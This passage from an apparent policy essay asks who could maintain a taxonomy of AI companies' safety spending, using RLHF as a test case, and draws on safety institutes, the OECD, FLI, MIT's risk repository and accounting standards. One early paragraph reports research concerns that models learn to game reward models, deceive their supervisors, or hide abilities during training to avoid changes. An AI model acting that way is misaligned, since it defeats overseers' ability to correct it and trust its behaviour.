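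The AI Security Institute doesn't have a single definition of alignment either. It runs the Alignment Project, a fund that awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research projects in its first round. The fund's website defines alignment as developing AI that operates "according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours", which would cover nearly all RLHF. The fund's criteria for funding projects are narrower. Under the institute's *Our priority research areas*, a project has to help stop AI systems from threatening collective security, or help design systems that would not attempt to. The institute's alignment team has an even narrower scope, which *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* limits to AI systems that act on their own, outside human control, in ways that could cause "egregious harm".

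Each definition suits its purpose, since a fund wants to attract applicants and a research team has to choose what to work on. Still, their variety suggests that ten institutes would find it hard to agree.

The fund comes closest to the test case when it decides which research on RLHF to support. The AI Security Institute's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists research on reward models, the part of RLHF that scores a model's answers. A model can learn to get high scores without giving good answers, and in the worst case it learns to deceive the people supervising it. The institute's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* adds the risk that a model hides its abilities during training to avoid unwanted changes. So the institute treats research into the flaws of RLHF as alignment work. It has had no reason to decide whether the routine RLHF that companies do to improve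 their products also counts.

### How independent are the institutes?

Developers can't cut the UK institute's core funding, and it publishes results they would rather not see. According to The New York Times, it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It also publishes quickly, and in April 2026 it released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model.

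But Anthropic chose to give it that access. The institute has no regulatory power, so it depends on developers' goodwill, as NIST's centre does. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not learn how the top models are trained, but the AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Neither account covers training costs.

The institute also hires from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, stepped back as chief technology officer in September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, which removed an obvious conflict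 of interest, but an outlook shared with the companies is harder to remove.

Classifying spending would be more awkward, because AI companies support a fund run by the AI Security Institute. The institute's *The Alignment Project* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the supporters. If OpenAI reported its contribution as safety spending, the institute would have to decide whether to count money given to its own fund. It would also have to make sure that OpenAI and the British government did not both count the same grant.

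Ministers have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the developers. In the same October package, HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models at a separate biosecurity laboratory.

A company would find it harder to influence ten institutes than one. But the Network appears to decide by consensus, so the company might be able to block a decision by persuading one member to object. The United States would be the obvious choice, since most of the largest frontier developers are American and NIST intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

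### Who is missing

According to The New York Times, China has a similar institute, but it is not in the Network. India's institute is not a member either, although the members arranged to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute can still study Chinese models when developers publish them. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute needed no help from the Chinese companies because anyone can download these models, but it cannot get the companies' research budgets this way.

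The members also have very different resources. The July guide mostly refers readers to tools and papers from American, British and Singaporean institutes. A smaller member could approve a definition of safety spending without having the staff to test it on real projects. Only the EU AI Office has strong legal powers over frontier developers, so the other members would have to rely on persuading developers to report.

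### Two declarations in autumn 2026

Political leaders have recently asked for more international oversight of frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carried the signatures of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September. The count had reached 21 countries a day later, reported Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories made three requests:

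1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

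The call doesn't mention the Network or safety spending. An institution with the power to verify what companies report would be a stronger candidate than the Network, but for now it is only an idea for governments to explore. The Network's members were also divided over the call. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU were among the first signatories, while Stanciuc lists the United States, the UK, France and Japan among those that had not signed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

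The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) did mention the Network on 9 November. Nine countries signed it, including the UK, France, Japan and Canada, as did nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories recognised that the Network could help make evaluation methods and results more comparable. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which again raises the question about templates that the Network has not settled.

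The declaration encourages the network to continue its present work but sets no budget or deadline. A taxonomy would make one of its promises easier to check, though. Developers committed to working on clear governance with "adequate resources", and nobody can tell whether resources are adequate without knowing what they are. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration.

### The test case at the Network

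Nobody at the Network has the job of deciding whether RLHF counts as safety work. The coordinator would probably write a draft, the members would discuss it at one of their meetings, and they would publish whatever they all accepted. A company that disagreed would have nowhere to appeal. If the members took up the question in January 2027 and worked at their earlier pace, they could publish a statement by the end of March and a fuller guide by August.

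RLHF could easily end up on the list of open questions. Individual institutes might then publish their own answers, as France, Canada and Singapore did with the questions from February. If those answers conflicted, the Network would have no evident procedure for choosing between them.

The UK institute's documents alone would support three different safety shares for the invented company. Under the fund's broad definition of alignment, all $200 million the company spends on RLHF would count, and the share would be 35 percent. If only refusal training counted, as a safeguard, the share would be 21 percent. If routine RLHF had to meet the alignment team's narrow definition, probably none of it would count, and the share would be 15 percent.

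The Network's own guide advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, state what they have left out, and measure the parts separately. Following this advice for spending would mean reporting RLHF on a separate line.

The institutes could also help whoever maintains the taxonomy by testing its rules. All ten could separately classify the same 100 anonymised project descriptions, including several kinds of RLHF, and publish how often each pair of institutes agreed. If the British and American institutes agreed on interpretability but not on refusal training, the drafters would know which rule to rewrite. The trial would take a few months and need no secretariat, but companies would have to supply the descriptions. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI would be reasonable to ask first, since they signed the Paris declaration.

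## Could the work be divided, or given to an independent group?

Several bodies could share the four tasks of maintaining a taxonomy: drafting it, ruling on disputed cases, collecting reports, and checking and revising the results. Most of the candidates are good at only one or two of these. Accounting already splits its work in a similar way. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes rules for company accounts, governments decide whether companies have to follow them, auditors check the accounts, and securities regulators punish violations.

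The people who decide how to classify work such as RLHF will be the first to notice when a definition doesn't work, so they should at least propose revisions. Collecting the figures is the easiest task to separate, because it depends more on legal powers and secure records than on knowledge of AI safety.

### Three ways to divide the work

The times in the table are rough estimates from how fast these bodies have worked before.

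| | Scientists draft, OECD adopts | Industry drafts, public body approves | Standards committee publishes, law requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | AI safety institutes | Frontier Model Forum or SAFA | SC 42 |
| Final text | Committee of OECD governments | NIST or the EU AI Office | National standards bodies, by vote |
| Ruling on RLHF | A panel of institute scientists, if the OECD delegates the job | The industry body, subject to a public veto | The regulator enforcing the law, then the courts |
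| Who pays | Taxpayers in member countries | Companies for drafting, taxpayers for review | Mostly the experts' employers, and taxpayers for enforcement |
| Time to a first answer | A year to 18 months | Six months to a year | Two years or more, plus the time to pass a law |

If scientists drafted the taxonomy, the institutes would write a rule on RLHF and try it on real project descriptions. The OECD's statisticians would check that a finance department could apply it, and governments would adopt it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* describes a similar split for scientific reports. Experts would write an annual report, and a council of governments could add dissenting footnotes or change the wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. Under that rule, 26 of the OECD's 38 members would have to agree to overrule the scientists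 on RLHF. But the OECD normally decides by consensus, so a single government could hold up the scientists' draft. The arrangement would probably fail at that step, most likely because of an American objection.

An industry body could draft the taxonomy faster than a public agency because its members can test each version on their own budgets. The agency would then publish the draft, take comments, and approve or reject it, much as the SEC does with FINRA's rules. But the agency would see only the draft the companies chose to send. If it rejected a rule that counts a lot of RLHF spending as safety, there would be no rule at all, so officials may accept a poor draft as better than nothing. The agency could avoid this by requiring several options, each with the share of spending that would count as safety, and by keeping the power to write its own.

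The taxonomy would have the widest reach if it were published as a standard and a law required its use. Since 2005, the EU has required listed companies to use the IASB's accounting standards in their consolidated accounts. But if a law names the 2030 edition of a standard, companies have to keep using that edition until legislators amend the law, and if it names the latest edition, an unelected committee can change a legal duty. Companies may also have to pay to read a standard they are legally required to use, since ISO and IEC sell theirs. In a 2024 case mainly about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to standards that form part of EU law.

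### What a statistical office could collect

In any of these arrangements, national statistical offices could collect the figures. Companies already give these offices information that they would resist giving a regulator. The US Census Bureau's survey of business R&D is compulsory, but a law called Title 13 lets the bureau use the answers only for statistics. An employee who reveals a company's answers faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

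The law protects even the copy of the form that a company keeps. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand such copies from a paper company, St. Regis, during an antitrust investigation. Congress changed the law the following year to prevent this.

A regulator can't credibly make the same promise, because its job is to act on what it learns. If the EU AI Office discovered that a developer spent almost nothing on security, people would expect it to investigate. A trade association has no power to compel answers, and its members compete with one another. A statistical office could ask what a company spent on RLHF, compare the answer with the company's total R&D, and query anything that looked wrong, without putting the company at legal risk or revealing its answers to rivals.

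The main problem is that there are so few frontier developers. Suppose that three companies in one country spend $500 million, $380 million and $20 million on safety, and the statistical office publishes the total of $900 million. The second company can subtract its own $380 million and learn that the largest spent no more than $520 million, which is within 4 percent of the truth. To prevent this, many offices withhold a total *T* when

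*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest answers and *p* is the margin of protection. With a 10 percent margin, the left side is $20 million and the right side is $50 million, so the office would withhold the total. Separate totals for interpretability or RLHF would be even harder to publish.

The office could ask the companies for permission, or the OECD could publish a combined total for several countries. In the United States, approved researchers can also study individual answers at secure data centres and publish results that don't identify any company. They could find out how differently companies treat RLHF, which would help whoever drafts the rules, but the results would probably arrive more than a year late.

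### Getting answers without legal powers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, publishes comparisons of named companies. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, FLI emailed 35 questions to nine companies. When asked about safety teams, OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects and Anthropic sent links to its web pages, but neither gave staff numbers.

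*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the Index's survey. Five companies had also taken part in the previous survey (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), but xAI had answered earlier surveys and then stopped. If the Index had published a total for safety staff, it could have changed simply because different companies answered.

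The Index also counts published research. It includes work "plausibly helpful" for averting large-scale risks from misuse or misaligned AI, and excludes capability research and papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). This rule would probably exclude a paper on using RLHF to make a chatbot more accurate, but would include one on using it to prevent deception. From 2023 to May 2026, the Index counts 46 publications by Anthropic, 40 by Google DeepMind, 28 by OpenAI, nine by Meta, four by Alibaba and none by the other four companies. One of those four, Z.ai, reported at least ten safety staff, so the count is a poor measure of effort.

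FLI's campaigning is the main objection to giving it the taxonomy. One of the Index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by FLI, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that opposes such a ban could reasonably doubt that FLI would classify RLHF neutrally. FLI leaves the grading to seven outside experts, chosen partly because they have no conflicts of interest, but they decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. That discretion is acceptable in grading but not in a taxonomy, which must apply the same rule to every company.

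FLI's funding raises similar doubts. Its largest gift by far was cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars, given in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now graded in FLI's Index, gave it $10 million in 2015. These gifts make FLI independent of most of the companies it grades, and xAI's failing grade doesn't suggest favouritism. Still, a body that ruled on budgets would need a broader range of funders.

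### Keeping versions straight

The team behind the MIT AI Risk Repository has more experience maintaining a taxonomy. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them by cause and by type of harm. Anyone can suggest a new source through a public form. The team reviews suggestions twice a year and accepted nine of the 78 it received between March and December 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four dated versions since August 2024 and what each added.

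Even so, the numbering has become inconsistent. In the researchers' paper, category 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 is fraud. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses them. This is harmless in a reference work, but if a company had reported spending $10 million under "4.2", nobody could be sure which category it meant. The number of these categories has also grown, from 23 in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) to 24. Permanent codes would prevent such confusion in a spending taxonomy, but only if someone had the job of checking them.

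The repository classifies risks, so it can't be used to settle the test case. A single RLHF run might reduce toxic content, false information, misuse and the pursuit of unwanted goals, which fall under four different headings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also maintains a taxonomy of measures against AI risks, which would be a better starting point. A more serious problem is that Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders can apply their categories consistently. They also acknowledge that the repository's future depends on continued institutional support, and promise to say on the website if it becomes a static archive. A regulator could not rely on a taxonomy that might stop being updated when a grant ran out.

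### Giving governments a voice without a veto

The *International AI Safety Report* involves governments without letting them control the text. The UK government commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the AI Security Institute and Mila provide the secretariat. Under the rules in the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), each country at the summit could nominate one member of an advisory panel. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, tries to reach consensus with the panel but makes the final decision. Members who still disagree can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

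Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the panel for the 2026 edition, which had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content. A similar team could probably answer the RLHF question within a few months and publish the strongest objections alongside its answer.

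Governments can tolerate this because the report makes no policy recommendations and has no legal effect. They would want more control over a definition that could cost their companies money. Some may already be distancing themselves from the report. The July 2025 panel list for the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* includes a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, but the 2026 edition does not name the United States among its countries.

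The chair's discretion also makes it easy to change the report's scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the 2026 edition concentrated on risks from the most advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues made the change after extensive consultation, and it was a sensible way to avoid duplicating a new UN panel's work. In a spending taxonomy, the same change would have removed whole categories of work from companies' totals.

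### How independent is independent?

An independent body would be cheap by the standards of AI safety funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, to give $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving could pay for a ten-person team, estimated earlier at $3 million a year, with 0.3 percent of that.

But Coefficient Giving would be an awkward sole funder. It already funds the MIT repository, though Slattery and colleagues say it has no role in the research, and it would be one of the main users of the figures. Much of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. The same bulletin projects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which has an even more direct interest in how OpenAI's RLHF is classified.

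The groups also share people. Stephen Casper worked on the Singapore Consensus, the MIT repository and the *International AI Safety Report*. Yi Zeng grades companies for FLI and was China's nominee to the report's panel. Risto Uuk, another author of the MIT paper, works at FLI. This isn't improper in a small field, but if all three groups endorsed the same rule on RLHF, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked.

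### Safeguards, and how they have worked in accounting

Five safeguards could protect any of these arrangements from capture: mixed funding, a cap on industry seats, published reasons for rulings, appeals to an outside body, and fixed review dates. The IFRS Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the IASB, has used versions of most of them for years, and its record is fairly encouraging.

The foundation's money comes from governments and national levies, companies, accounting firms, and sales of its publications. The danger of relying on donors was clear by 2001, when the energy company Enron was considering a contribution and its auditor asked whether the money would bring access to the rule-making process. A taxonomy body could limit each funder to 15 percent of its budget, so that it would need at least seven funders and could survive losing any one. It could also require payment several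 years in advance.

Full-time IASB members must leave their previous employers and give up any right to return. That is stricter than a cap on industry seats and would be hard to copy in AI, where few experts would give up a company career for a committee. A more practical rule might give company employees two of nine votes and require everyone else to declare their interests. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* compares several ways to handle these declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a committee review the forms in confidence. Publication seems better for a taxonomy, because a company that lost a ruling could check whether a voter had a stake in a competitor.

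The foundation's interpretations committee is the best model for the test case. Companies had asked how to classify cryptocurrency, which did not exist when the IASB wrote its main categories. In March 2019 the committee published a provisional answer with its reasons, took comments, and confirmed the answer in June. Under that answer, a holding is normally an intangible asset, or inventory if the company holds it for sale in the ordinary course of business. Many accountants disliked the answer, but they knew what it was and the reasons for it. A similar committee could classify RLHF in about three months.

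Outside appeal is the foundation's weakest safeguard. Its trustees hear complaints that the IASB broke its procedures, but they do not decide whether an accounting rule is right. A taxonomy body could do better by sending appeals to a few people who had no role in the original ruling, perhaps including a statistician and a retired judge, and giving them 60 days to decide. Scheduled reviews are a stronger safeguard. The IASB reviews each major new standard after companies have used it for at least two years. AI changes fast enough that yearly reviews of a taxonomy would make more sense, with any change taking effect at the start of a reporting period.

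The system failed under political pressure in October 2008. As asset prices collapsed, European leaders wanted to let banks reclassify some investments to avoid reporting their falling market values. The EU threatened to write its own exception into the rules. Within days, the IASB gave way without public consultation and let banks backdate the change to July. The safeguards were designed to stop companies from buying influence, and they did little against the EU, whose departure would have greatly reduced the standards' reach.

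The foundation later tightened its procedures, so the IASB can now shorten a consultation in an emergency if three-quarters of the trustees approve, but it cannot skip one. Public authorities also set up a monitoring board in 2009 to oversee the trustees. The US government, or two or three large developers threatening to leave together, could put the kind of pressure on a safety taxonomy that the EU put on the IASB in 2008. A minimum comment period that nobody can waive would make that pressure visible, though it would not remove it.

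These rules need to exist before the first dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN's scientific panel on AI, so they passed a vague resolution that did not say how the panel should set its working methods. A taxonomy body founded on similarly vague terms would end up writing its appeal procedure while a company was waiting to use it.

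### Rival taxonomies

With so many plausible maintainers, two or more might each publish a taxonomy. Several groups have already done this for AI risks. Slattery and colleagues sorted these risks into 24 categories and found that the existing frameworks they reviewed covered only eight on average. They also warn of "jingle jangle" problems, in which people use one name for different things or different names for the same thing. For example, "privacy" may mean that a model doesn't leak its training data, or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens.

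Rival taxonomies of spending would do more damage, because each company could report under whichever one made it look best. A table matching their categories would limit this. Suppose taxonomy A counts only RLHF that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, while taxonomy B also counts RLHF that teaches honesty. The invented company spends $150 million of its $1 billion budget on other safety work, and divides its $200 million of RLHF into three parts.

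| Part of the RLHF budget | Cost | Taxonomy A | Taxonomy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing dangerous requests | $60 million | Safety | Safety |
| Giving honest answers | $50 million | Not safety | Safety |
| Everything else | $90 million | Not safety | Not safety |
| Company's total safety share | | 21% | 26% |

If the company publishes the three parts, anyone can calculate its share under both taxonomies, which isn't possible if it publishes only "21 percent under taxonomy A". The matching table therefore works only if companies report in pieces small enough for every taxonomy to use, and the rival bodies would have to agree at least on those pieces.

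Matching every taxonomy to one common list would also be easier than matching each pair. Six taxonomies would need 15 tables to cover every pair (6 × 5 / 2), but only six to match each one to the list. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a large-scale example from AI policy, in which the MIT team and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, matched more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies at once.

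An independent group could maintain the common list without any legal powers, and it would not have to decide whether RLHF is safety work. Some items would still not fit. Slattery and colleagues could place only 87 percent of the risks they collected in their categories by type of harm, mostly because the original descriptions were too vague or did not describe a risk. A matching table for budgets would need a line for spending that nobody could place, and a large figure on that line would justify asking the company for more detail.
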